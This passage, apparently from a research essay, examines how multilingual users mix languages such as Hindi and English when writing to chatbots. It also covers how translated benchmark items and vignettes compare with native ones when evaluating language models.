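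*The Invisible Gap* (2026), another group's study of how well models write romanised Indian languages, still relied on the 83% and 73% figures in November 2026. These figures are strong evidence against testing Hindi only in Devanagari, at least for services like this one. They don't measure how often users mix languages, since a romanised message may be pure Hindi. One pregnant woman wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and avoid in the eighth month. The count records this as romanised Hindi, but the message also has a code-mixing index of 11.1 if "month" counts as English. The messages also come from conversations between patients and care providers, so many senders may have expected a person to read them.

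Data from a hospital chatbot in an Indian city come closer to the right setting, but the published count doesn't show how often users mixed languages. In *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*, Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram (2024) collected 749 questions from cataract patients and their companions, and classed 666 of them (89%) as English. They assigned each mixed or romanised question to its matrix language. "Can I eat before the kanna operation?", which uses the Tamil word for "eye", presumably counts as English. "Agar operation ke baad pain ho raha hai, to kya karna hai?" ("If there is pain after the operation, what should I do?") would count as Hindi despite its two English words.

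The collection may also contain less mixing than the hospital's patients produced. Gumma and colleagues kept only questions for which a doctor had approved GPT-4's draft answer without changes. If GPT-4 answered mixed questions less well, this filter would have removed a larger share of them. Some patients had spoken their questions, and a speech recognition program determined the spelling and script.

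The available evidence on Arabic written in Latin letters, often called Arabizi, is about attitudes. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), a survey of Arabic speakers, 9 of the 18 participants who preferred Arabizi to Arabic script mentioned convenience. One lived abroad without an Arabic keyboard and used ChatGPT to help type in Arabic. A few said that North African dialects have many loanwords, which blend in better in Latin letters. The survey does not measure the share of Arabizi in chatbot traffic. The share of Taglish, the mixture of Tagalog and English, is also unknown, because the deployed services with usable counts are Indian.

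Messages between people are no substitute for messages to chatbots. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* contains 355,641 messages from students in Singapore, but the researchers had asked for conversations that included language mixing, so the share of mixed messages reflects that request more than the students' habits.

A usable estimate would require little labelling. If fluent speakers read 1,000 randomly chosen messages from Indian users and found 30 that mixed languages, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 4%. The messages would have to come from many different users, or the range would be wider. The speakers should record the four habits separately and see the earlier messages in each conversation, since a switch between messages can't be detected from one message alone.

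### Preference and expectation

If users rarely mix languages because they prefer to keep them apart, a test set needs few mixed prompts. But they may instead avoid mixing because they expect the model to handle mixed prompts poorly, in which case the low rate may rise as models improve.

The answers from students in Curaçao and Aruba gave some support to the second explanation. Most of the students spoke the Creole with family (74%) and friends (83%), and 60% named Dutch as their language at university. With AI, 67% named English, which was not the leading language in any other part of their lives. Students also switched languages about 1.3 fewer times for each additional point of familiarity with AI on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that frequent users may have learned that English gets better results.

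Singh found that three models made up more answers in Hindi and Hinglish than in English when the underlying facts were the same. *Beyond Bilingual* summarises earlier interviews and observations by Choi, Lee and Lee (2023), in which multilingual people treated conversational agents as speakers of one language. They avoided languages they did not expect the agent to handle, and changed how they spoke after a failed exchange.

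The link with familiarity, though, comes from an exploratory analysis of 35 students, and those who use AI most may also study in English most, which could explain the link. When the students rated how comfortable they felt switching languages with a chatbot compared with a person, they averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral. Their answers to the reversed question did not mirror this, so the questions may not have measured comfort very well.

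Users may also be copying how the bot writes without thinking about its abilities. People tend to adopt the wording of whoever they are talking to. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured this in WildChat by checking how much more often a user chose a type of word when ChatGPT had just used it. In English, the increase for common nouns was 14 percentage points, close to the 10–13 points in conversations between people. ChatGPT's own increase was 44 points. Blevins compared wording within one language, so the result does not show that users copy a bot's choice of language, but it makes it likely that users will mix languages less with a bot that opens in English and never mixes than with a person who mixes.

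*Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) varied how a Spanish–English bot switched languages. The researchers found signs that participants adjusted to the bot, but the number of mixed messages stayed about the same whichever strategy it used. Participants did worse on their task when the bot switched unpredictably between sentences. A researcher who wants to encourage natural mixing therefore cannot just have the bot alternate at random.

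People do mix languages with some AI systems. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Speaking Assistant*, gave 31 Chinese speakers a tool that turned rough notes into English sentences during a live discussion with two native English speakers. The participants used it 76 times, and 28 of their inputs (37%) mixed Chinese and English. The mixed inputs tended to be longer, averaging 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 18 for Chinese alone and 10 for English alone. A typical mixed input read "map is most important" in English, followed by a request in Chinese to give reasons.

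The setting explains much of the contrast with Curaçao and Aruba. The tool accepted any language and always produced English, so participants did not have to worry about the language of the reply. The objects they discussed had English names on the screen, and participants had little time. In interviews, they said they chose whichever language was quicker to type or made it easier to organise their thoughts. One wrote in English because a translation from Chinese "could be a bit off", so both convenience and expectations about the system evidently influenced this group.

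A bad experience with a chatbot in one language may affect how people use it in another. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) had people write two charity advertisements with an AI assistant, one in Spanish and one in English. Those who started with the weaker Spanish assistant then used the English one less. The experiment measured how much people relied on the assistant, not which language they chose. But if experience carries over in this way, someone who gets a poor answer in Papiamentu might become more cautious with the chatbot in general.

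A better test would randomly assign multilingual users to bots that differ only in what they reveal about their abilities. One bot would open in English, as in Curaçao and Aruba. A second would also open in English, but say that it understands mixed messages and show this by answering one correctly. If users mixed languages more with the second bot, that would suggest they had held back because they doubted a bot would understand, although a third bot that itself mixes would be needed to separate this effect from imitation. Participants' messages to friends would give a baseline, though switching languages among friends also carries social meaning that it may lack in a private chat with a machine. If reassurance increased mixing, existing logs would understate how much people would mix with a more capable model, and a test set weighted by those logs would contain too few mixed prompts.

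## Reading what a switch of language conveys

The message about the job abroad switches from Hindi to English and back. If the writer switched for a reason, a test that uses a one-language version leaves out something a bilingual friend would have noticed. That version loses much less if the switching was only habit.

### Gumperz and Myers-Scotton

*Beyond Bilingual* summarises two long-standing linguistic accounts of why people switch languages. One, by John Gumperz, distinguishes two kinds of switching. In *situational switching*, the language changes because the situation does. Two colleagues might speak Hindi over lunch and English once a meeting starts. In *metaphorical switching*, the situation stays the same, and the speaker uses the other language for its associations. A remark in Hindi during the meeting may sound like one friend talking to another.

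In Carol Myers-Scotton's account, most settings have an *unmarked* choice, the way of speaking that everybody expects. A *marked* choice departs from it and can signal a change in the relationship, such as more distance. The expected language depends more on the setting than on the speaker, and it can be an official language that nobody present speaks at home. Mixing languages can also be the expected choice.

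This makes a single message hard to interpret. If the writer has used Hinglish throughout the conversation, "woh khush nahi hain" is probably just how they write. After ten messages in English, the same words would stand out, and a friend might take them as a sign that the subject had become personal. A model can't tell these cases apart if the test item includes no earlier messages.

### What switches can do

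Linguists have also described many specific functions of switching, but attempts to list them all have failed, as Rudra, Rijhwani and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding Language Preference for Expression of Opinion and Sentiment*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Function | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Papa ne bola, "We'll see" | Dad said, "We'll see" |
| Emphasis by repetition | I'm going. Main ja rahi hoon. | I'm going. I'm going. |
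| Comment on a fact | The salary is double. Phir bhi khush nahi hain! | The salary is double. They're still not happy! |
| Filling a lexical gap | For them it's about izzat | For them it's about *izzat* (honour and standing in others' eyes) |
| Humour | Mummy ka final verdict: rejected | Mum's final verdict: rejected |
| Solidarity | Yaar, what do I do? | Mate, what do I do? |
| Distance | Theek hai. As you wish. | Fine. As you wish. |

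The categories overlap. "We'll see" might be in English because the father said it in English, or because the writer wants him to sound like a manager.

An analyst can also easily find a function for almost any switch. In the Curaçao and Aruba study, a model labelled what had prompted each switch, and human reviewers checked the labels. Between 89% and 97% of the switches, depending on the group, followed a new question from the bot. But the researchers had instructed the bot to end every turn with a question, as they acknowledge, so nearly any switch would have fitted that label.

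### The job-offer message in three versions

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maine unko bola ki I got the offer but woh khush nahi hain |
| Plain English | I told them I got the offer, but they are not happy |
| Formal Hindi | Maine unhein bataya ki mujhe naukri ka prastav mila hai, parantu ve prasann nahin hain |

The formal Hindi is in Latin letters only to make comparison easier.

The writer may have put "I got the offer" in English because they use English for everything to do with work, or because they are repeating the wording of an English email. The phrase may also be a quotation, since Hindi speakers often report speech by keeping the original words after *ki* ("that"). The plain English version hides these possibilities because the phrase no longer stands out from the words around it.

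The formal Hindi version changes the situation slightly because Hindi has no word for "the". "The offer" suggests that the parents already knew about the application, whereas *naukri ka prastav* could be any job offer, perhaps one that took them by surprise. A chatbot might reasonably give different advice to someone who had applied in secret.

In the Hindi part of the message, *khush* is the everyday word for "happy". *Prasann* is also correct, but it suits a speech or an official letter better than a complaint about one's parents, and *parantu* for "but" is similarly stiff. A reader of the formal version might picture an older or more reserved writer. Plain English is closer to the original tone, though it loses the contrast between the languages used for job and family.

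Hindi speakers use the plural forms *unko* and *hain* for several people and also for one person they respect, as most would a parent. With two parents the plural is required anyway, so it isn't evidence of respect. If only the father objected, "woh khush nahi hain" would be respectful and "woh khush nahi hai" familiar or even rude. Both become "he is not happy" in English, so anyone translating that sentence back into Hindi has to guess which form the writer would have used.

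The same thing happens with "you". In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (2020), Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues had linguists translate users' mixed messages into English for a chatbot, then add Hindi to its replies. One reply addressed the user as *aap*, the respectful "you". The user answered with *tum*, the familiar form, and asked whether the bot was their friend. The chatbot received only "So are you my friend?", which lost the familiarity.

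All three versions of the job-offer message would probably work for testing whether a model understands that the parents object. The formal Hindi is the worst substitute for testing the tone or kind of advice the model gives, because it changes who seems to be writing. Everyday Hindi that keeps the word "offer" would avoid much of that change.

### Emotion and the choice of language

The writer reports good news in English and unhappiness in Hindi, which fits an old idea about bilinguals. Through interviews and two decades of research, the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele found that most multilingual people prefer to swear, have emotional conversations and think emotional thoughts in their dominant language, usually their mother tongue. He attributes this to emotional words feeling stronger in that language.

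Rudra and colleagues looked for a similar preference on Twitter. They collected 430,000 posts from about 125,000 users between December 2014 and February 2015, using Indian hashtags about sport, films, politics and current events. They used programs to identify each post's language, whether it expressed an opinion, and whether that opinion was positive, negative or neutral. The table covers the roughly 240,000 posts by users who wrote in both languages. The positive shares are calculated from the other two columns.

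| Language and script | Negative posts | Positive posts | Negative posts per positive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16% | 46% | 0.35 |
| Romanised Hindi | 24% | 16% | 1.46 |
| Devanagari Hindi | 18% | 6% | 3.00 |

Rudra and colleagues conclude that bilinguals prefer Hindi for negative opinions. The table suggests that their preference for English when praising something is at least as important. The share of negative posts was 8 percentage points higher in romanised Hindi than in English, but the share of positive posts was 30 points lower. Film publicity may explain some of the praise, since the hashtags included #BlockbusterMSG and #MSG3successfulweeks. It cannot explain all of it, because posts about politics showed the same pattern. Even in romanised Hindi, positive opinions about films outnumbered negative ones by almost two to one.

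The result most relevant to the job-offer message comes from 3,357 posts that each had at least five Hindi words in a row and five English words in a row. Posts that were negative in Hindi and positive in English were about ten times as common as the reverse. Over 90% of the swear words in these posts were Hindi.

The programs identified the type of opinion correctly only 62–64% of the time, and even the two linguists who labelled the training examples agreed on just 68% of them. If errors were equally likely in both directions, they would have made the ten-to-one ratio smaller, so the true contrast could be larger. But Rudra and colleagues trained a separate program for each language, and if the Hindi one labelled too many opinions "negative", it would have exaggerated the contrast. For this reason, they ran no significance tests.

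Even with a reliable ratio, we could not tell why the writer of the job-offer message switched languages, because the good news is also about work and the bad news is also about family. It would help to ask bilingual speakers to write about a rejected application and delighted parents. If they still write about the job in English, the topic explains the switch better than whether the news is good or bad.

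Anger about a cricket match is also a poor guide to private distress. The donated ChatGPT histories from India are more relevant, and in them people used English somewhat less often when expressing feelings about emotional struggles.

### Moral judgment in a foreign language

Language may also affect people's judgments. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Psychologists call this choice *utilitarian* because it favors the best total outcome. Costa and colleagues argued that a foreign language provokes a weaker emotional response, so intuitive objections to killing have less influence.

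Later studies found the effect mainly in *personal* dilemmas, where the reader would have to use force on the victim. One is the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man in front of it. In the trolley dilemma, the reader only has to pull a switch. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found more utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma but not to the trolley dilemma. Emotions were weaker in both, but this did not account for the change in judgment. Geipel and colleagues suggested that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to call to mind.

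*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. Among people with an intermediate command of the foreign language, the effect appeared in nearly 85% of experiments with personal dilemmas and was absent from about 80% of those with impersonal ones. Among highly proficient people, it was inconsistent even for personal dilemmas. It also seemed to disappear between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian.

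Counting significant results makes the effect seem sturdier than it is, because a count doesn't measure the effect's size. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) found an effect only for personal dilemmas, and it was smaller than the usual threshold for a "small" effect. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reports inconsistent results from two preregistered studies. The effect also varies across more realistic dilemmas. In a study of 160 Spanish–English bilinguals described in Nebrija University's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement*, it appeared when participants decided whether to report a friend's crime to the police, but not when they decided whether to confess to cheating on a partner.

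The cause is in dispute. Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues that reading a second language takes effort, which pushes people towards simply counting outcomes. But Peressotti (2026), in *The Effect of Language Context on Bilinguals’ Moral Judgments*, reports similar effects in people who learned a foreign language at school and in speakers of a regional language, although the groups differ in proficiency and in how emotional the languages feel to them. So weak command of a language is unlikely to be the only cause.

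This matters when researchers compare a model with people. If Hindi speakers judge the job-offer vignette in English, their answers may differ slightly from those they would give in Hindi. It is safer to have them judge each version in the language it is written in. The effect does not explain why a model's advice changes between English and Hindi, because it concerns people who learned one language later or less well than another.

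### How users react to bots that mix

In the study by Bawa and colleagues, 91 people from India first talked to a chatbot in English, for up to 15 turns or 15 minutes. They then talked to one of two versions that also used Hindi. The first version, given to 46 people, mixed the languages in every reply. The second began in English, added a little Hindi, and used more only if the user did the same. Three linguists helped produce the chatbot's replies because the software of the time could not mix languages well.

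On seven-point scales, participants rated the mixing bots higher than the English one for conversational ability (5.28 against 4.46) and for being humanlike (5.24 against 4.39). In their comments, 53% indicated that the mixing had improved their opinion, 13% that it had worsened it, and 34% that it had made no difference. Complaints included awkward sentences and too much mixing. Among the 64 participants who mixed languages themselves, the bot that always mixed and the more cautious one scored almost the same for being humanlike (5.5 and 5.38).

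The ratings probably overstate the benefit of mixing languages. Everyone used the English bot first, so novelty or practice could have helped the second one. Bawa and colleagues chose this order because meeting a mixing bot first would have changed what people expected of an English one, but it makes the effect of mixing hard to separate from the effect of order. The linguists also reworded the mixed replies but passed on the English ones almost unchanged, so some of the humanlike quality may have come from their edits.

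The map-task experiments in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* avoided the second problem by using GPT-4 and automatic rules. One partner described a route on a map and the other tried to draw it. The researchers recruited about 50 fluent Spanish speakers in the United States for each version of the bot. In the first experiment, a bot that changed language at random scored 70 out of 100 for enjoyment, compared with 84 for an unmodified bot, and participants found it harder to communicate with. Neither participants' speed nor the accuracy of their routes differed significantly between bots in this experiment, although the paper's abstract describes people as less successful with random switching. A bot that always switched away from the language the participant had just used did no worse than the unmodified one, which surprised the researchers.

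In the second experiment, which was about grammar, the bot wrote Spanish with English nouns. Spanish–English bilinguals often say "el spoon", with the masculine article, although the Spanish word for spoon is feminine, but they do not say "la fork", with the feminine article for a noun that is masculine in Spanish. Average enjoyment was 86 for all-Spanish messages, 84 for the "el spoon" pattern and 75 for the "la fork" pattern. Participants also drew more accurate routes with "el spoon" than with all-Spanish messages.

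However, a bot that matched every article to the gender of the Spanish noun ("el fork", "la spoon") scored only 78 for enjoyment. It replaced both masculine and feminine nouns with English ones, while the other two bots replaced only one gender, so people may have disliked the amount of mixing. Comparing the "el spoon" and "la fork" bots is fairer, and participants rated their own success at 75 with the first and 68 with the second. Users evidently notice when a bot mixes languages in a way that bilingual speakers do not.

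Models can now write mixed-language text without a linguist's help. An early version of ChatGPT understood Spanglish but almost always failed to write it, according to the blog post *ChatGPT understands, but largely does not generate Spanglish (and other code-mixed) text*. In *German-English Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 produced German–English text with roughly the same overall pattern of switching as real speakers. People rated GPT-4o's text as more natural, although it switched more conservatively and Llama's text was statistically closer to real speech. This ability alone doesn't justify mixing languages unasked, since the multilingual users whom Choi, Lee and Lee interviewed in 2023 cared more that an agent understood their mixed messages than that it mixed languages itself.

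### Whether models pick up the signal

Recognising an emotion in mixed text is easier than recognising what the switch adds to it. A model can tell that the parents are unhappy from the word *khush* and the negation alone. The programs that Rudra and colleagues trained in 2016 identified the type of opinion in mixed posts 63% of the time, about as often as in single-language posts. That result doesn't show whether the programs recognised what the switch added, and it is far too old to indicate what current models can do.

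According to Myers-Scotton, noticing a marked choice requires knowing which choice was expected. *Do LLMs model human linguistic variation?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models know this. Hindi–English speakers can often use either a Hindi or an English verb in the same sentence, such as "tay kiya" or "decide kiya" for "decided". The researchers collected native speakers' judgments on 30 pairs of verbs and compared them with models' *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a model. Perplexity was not reliably lower for the versions that speakers preferred, though some models predicted the preferences to an extent after training on examples. Perplexity is an indirect test, and a model might do better if asked which version sounded normal.

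A model can also fail to follow a switch of language between messages. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova translated parts of 182 conversations so that the user changed language midway. When the user left English for another language, five models replied in the new language 89–99% of the time. When the user returned to English, GPT-5 followed in over 95% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so in under 8%. The answers were equally accurate in either language, so a test that scored only accuracy would have missed the difference. The difference could matter a good deal to a user who had gone back to English to make the conversation more businesslike.

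### Habit and convenience

Many switches probably convey nothing in particular. The preferences between Hindi and English verbs varied in ways that the 2026 study could not explain. Rudra and colleagues found that writers moved between fact and opinion as they changed language in 46% of the mixed posts, but showed no clear preference for which language they used for each. In the job-offer message, the switch back to Hindi comes after "but". If the writer had wanted to set the family apart in Hindi, *lekin* would have been the obvious word, so "but" is more likely just the word that came to mind first.

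People also have less reason to switch languages for social effect when they write to a chatbot. Most research on written switching concerns public or semi-public posts, where the choice of language shows readers who the writer is. *Beyond Bilingual* notes that a private chat has no such audience. English may have become the expected language for talking to software, whatever the topic. If so, using it reveals little about the writer's attitude to work.

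People can have social motives for switching language even without an audience. Bawa and colleagues cite research showing that people are polite to computers, and the participant who called the bot *tum* was treating it as a partner of some kind. Still, without evidence from the conversation, habit is the safer assumption for a single borrowed word or a stray "but". Such words belong in a test item because people write that way, and a model should not lose marks for finding no meaning in the switch. If the test does depend on what a switch conveys, several bilingual speakers should first say independently how they read it. If they disagree, there is no correct reading to score the model against.

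## Using translated test items and checking them

A difference in scores between languages is easiest to interpret when every version of a test has the same questions, as translated versions do. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) instead had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages about locally familiar topics, such as a singer unknown outside Sweden. The 11 models they tested scored higher in Tagalog than in every other language but one. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions, but they could not be sure because the questions differed between languages.

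Matched items also make a small study more sensitive. Suppose that a chatbot recommends taking a job abroad in 30 of 50 English vignettes and 22 of 50 Hindi ones. If the Hindi vignettes tell different stories, the gap could well be due to chance. If they are translations, the researcher can compare the advice within each pair. The advice might differ in only ten pairs, with the chatbot recommending the job only in English in nine of them and only in Hindi in one. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

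Test items can also be written in another language and translated into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev also had translators do this for all the local questions. In their ranking of languages from easiest to hardest, Bengali moved from 26th to 4th after its questions were translated. The models therefore probably had more trouble with Bengali than with the content of the questions.

These advantages depend on the two versions having the same meaning. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, list comparable scores as a benefit of translated benchmarks, but argue that machine translation cannot guarantee them until people have checked the translations. An error can change the question, traces of English can affect the answer, and even a flawless translation can describe a situation that means little to the target users.

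### Translation errors

The errors in the table come from EU20, a set of five English benchmarks translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) presents them as cases where a model answered the English question correctly but got the translated one wrong.

| Language | Original wording | Translation | What changed |
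|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wrong | *Faux* ("false") | A moral judgment became a factual one |
| Danish | Shorter distance | *Kortere tid* ("shorter time") | A question about stopping distance became one about stopping time |
| Slovenian | Feet, cubic feet | Metres, cubic metres | The calculation no longer works |

The French error would ruin a study of moral judgment, since an act can be wrong without anything about it being false.

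To estimate how such errors affect accuracy, Thellmann and colleagues had four language models mark errors in 651 translated questions, then examined the answers of eight models. Their analysis adjusted for language, benchmark, model, whether the model had answered the English original correctly, and whether the original was itself faulty. Where a translation had a marked error, the chance of a correct answer was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower, depending on which model had marked the errors. On questions that a model had answered correctly in English, the chance was 6.1 to 10.7 points lower.

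GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, and having any error was associated with a loss of 6.8 points. Multiplying the two gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points, so the translation alone could account for a gap of that size between English and Estonian.

The estimate depends on how accurately GPT-5.2 marked the errors. In a sample of 225 texts, its agreement with professional translators about the location of errors was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 63% also includes problems of style. Barth and Rehm cite an earlier manual check of suspicious EU20 translations that put the error rate at no more than 2.3%, which is presumably lower because the check counted only serious errors. The analysis is also correlational, so some of the loss may come from passages that are both hard to translate and hard to understand in any wording.

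Errors affected comparisons between models much less. When Thellmann and colleagues estimated what each model would have scored without the errors, the ranking hardly changed. Hupkes and Bogoychev found something similar when they compared human translations with Google's. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points, but the two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.97. The effect also varied by language, and the models did better on the machine translations in Russian, Swedish and Urdu. A researcher comparing two models can therefore tolerate translation errors that would mislead someone comparing scores in Urdu and English.

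Translation can also change the force of a text without any obvious mistake. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, built HausaSafeLM by translating 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa with Google Translate, each with a prompt, a good reply and a bad one. People then edited 3,000 of these, partly to restore the harmful intent of the bad replies, because machine translation softens harmful language. The paper does not report how often this happened. If requests are softened in the same way, a model that refuses a request in English but answers its Hausa translation may have responded sensibly to both.

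### English cues that survive translation

An accurate translation can still be recognisable as a translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish European Parliament speeches originally in German from those people had translated from English. It was right 99.8% of the time, using features such as sentence length, the choice of function words (words like "of" and "but") and the order of parts of speech. The passages were about 2,000 tokens long, so a three-line vignette would provide much less evidence. Having a model write directly in German does not fully avoid the problem, as the researchers found signs of translationese in model-generated text in every language they tested.

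Such traces could inflate scores, because a model that learned most of its facts in English might recognise an English turn of phrase in a Chinese question and answer correctly despite weak Chinese. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) looked for this effect in Chinese translations of two benchmarks and got different results with different methods. The benchmarks were MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties.

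The researchers first translated the Chinese questions back into English, then tested three GPT models on both the original English questions and the back-translations. The models scored 2.2 points higher on the originals (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). The interval included zero after excluding the model whose replies the scoring program most often failed to read. Even a more reliable difference would have been hard to interpret, because translating the questions back into English adds its own errors.

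Lin and colleagues then compared translated MMLU with questions from real Chinese exams. The GPT models did about equally well on both. Two Chinese models did much better on the native exams: Qwen-max scored 85.1% on them and 72.7% on the translated questions, and DeepSeek's chat model scored 84.5% and 76.7%. A third Chinese model, GLM-4.5, scored slightly higher on the translated questions. The translated questions may understate the first two models' ability, but those models may also be familiar with Chinese exams.

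In the most informative comparison, a language model rewrote 119 translated MMLU questions in more natural Chinese, keeping the content and answer options the same. If English cues had been raising the scores, the rewriting should have lowered them. Instead, the average for five models rose by 2.5 points, with a range of −1.7 to 7.1, so the rewriting may have had no effect.

Most of the gain came from questions that Lin and colleagues call "high-residue", where scores rose by 10.3 points. On "low-residue" questions, scores fell by 1.5 points. A high-residue question was one that all three GPT models got right in English and at least one got wrong in Chinese, so the label did not depend on anyone judging how English the Chinese sounded. Scores on questions chosen for recent failures tend to rise on a second attempt with almost any new wording, and the GPT models could not improve on questions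 they had already answered correctly. The difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that awkward Chinese caused the errors.

Inherited cues seem to be a minor problem for Chinese multiple-choice tests, where every question has one right answer. Advice can vary more with the wording. For example, the stiffness of the formal Hindi job-offer message could reasonably change the tone of a chatbot's reply.

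### Content that is foreign to the target users

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English MMLU questions. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture. The Moral Scenarios subject is the clearest warning for anyone who writes vignettes, because its instructions ask about moral standards in the US. A model can answer the Hindi translation correctly by knowing American norms, so its answer may not show how it would judge the case for someone in India.

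Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. On average, they found 5.7 rank changes for the sensitive questions and 3.4 for the others. Culture may not explain all of this difference. More than half of the sensitive questions came from the humanities, while 45% of the others were about science, technology or mathematics, and models differ in which subjects they are good at. The sensitive set was also smaller, which makes its rankings less stable.

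*MultiLoKo* compares questions that speakers of each language wrote about their own region with questions translated from English. A model's scores on the two sets differed by as much as 22 points in a single language. The translated questions were easier in some languages and harder in others, so the averages across languages were close and the ranking of the models did not change. But a developer who relied on the translated questions could have chosen the wrong languages to improve.

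Better wording cannot fix this kind of problem. Suppose the English vignette says the writer would lose their employer's health insurance by leaving the job. A translator can put that into perfect Hindi, but for users who have never had insurance through a job, it is no longer a serious reason to stay.

### When a translated test can replace a native one

If native tests are better than translated ones, their results should agree more closely with users' opinions of the models. Wu and colleagues checked this for 30 models by comparing benchmark rankings with rankings from user votes on Chatbot Arena. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a test made from Chinese exams, compared with 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for a human-translated version.

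The comparison is a weaker argument against translation than it looks, although it has become a standard one. CMMLU, which is in Chinese, was the only native test of its kind in the analysis. Human translation raised the correlation by only 0.01, so poor translation can hardly explain the gap. The subject of a test evidently mattered more than whether it was translated, since two other translated tests in Chinese matched the votes better than CMMLU did. ARC, a set of school science questions, had a correlation of 0.82, and MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, had one of 0.86.

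Correlations like these have another weakness, which the invented scores below illustrate. The reading test stands for a model's general ability in the language.

| Model | Reading test | Translated exam | Native exam | Local facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 82 | 58 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 74 | 62 |
| C | 70 | 64 | 61 | 44 |
| D | 70 | 56 | 53 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 44 | 41 | 25 |
| F | 50 | 36 | 33 | 25 |

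The translated exam ranks the models in almost the same order as both native tests, mainly because strong models do well at everything. Comparing only models with equal reading scores removes that effect. In each such pair (A and B, C and D, E and F), the first model beats the second by 8 points on both the translated and the native exam, so the translated exam helps predict native exam scores even when reading scores are known. On local facts, A is 4 points behind B, C is 4 ahead of D, and E and F are level, so the translated exam does not help predict knowledge of local facts once reading scores are known.

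Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, did this for 29 real models in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. They call a translated test a valid proxy if it leads to the same conclusions as a native one after accounting for the models' general strength. They used regression to estimate the same comparison from all the models at once, because real models rarely have identical scores. They first predicted each model's native score from its size and its Belebele score in that language. Then they added its score on machine-translated MMLU and measured how much more of the variation between models this explained.

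| Native test | Agreement on model order | Extra variation explained | Evidence for the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Quiz from Norway's public broadcaster | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
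| Small set of Estonian exam questions | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

Agreement is 1 when the two tests order the models identically. At 0.89, they order about 94% of pairs of models the same way, and at 0.51, about 75%. Evidence is "robust" if the improvement remained significant when the researchers removed each of 17 model families in turn. The third column shows how much variation is explained beyond what size and reading ability already explain. Those two explained 95.4% of the variation on the Estonian school exams, so the extra 2.4% is about half of what was left. The 3.5% for Swedish facts is larger but so uncertain that it could be chance.

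Translated MMLU worked best where the native test covered similar school and university subjects. Local content alone did not make it fail, since the Norwegian quiz had robust support despite being largely about Norwegian culture. The result for Swedish facts is ambiguous because that test was also the only one in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Belebele, the reading test used as a control, is also translated, so part of the "general strength" in the baseline comes from a translated test. The study may therefore understate the information that translated tests in general provide.

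A translated vignette will plausibly work when people in both places face much the same situation, and fail when the dilemma depends on local institutions. This is an extrapolation from exam results, since none of these native tests includes requests for advice.

### Translating a vignette

The researcher should check the English text first, because a translator may preserve its errors. One English science question in EU20 said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake. The researcher should also list the facts that must stay the same in translation. For the job-abroad vignette, these include who objects, how strongly, whether they knew about the application, and the writer's age and sex.

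Translating a test item into Hindi can require specifying the writer's sex, even if the English never mentions it. "I want to go" is *main jaana chahti hoon* if the writer is a woman and *main jaana chahta hoon* if the writer is a man. The choice could affect the results, because a chatbot might well advise a daughter differently from a son. The researcher should choose deliberately and state the writer's sex in both languages, or use both the female and male versions.

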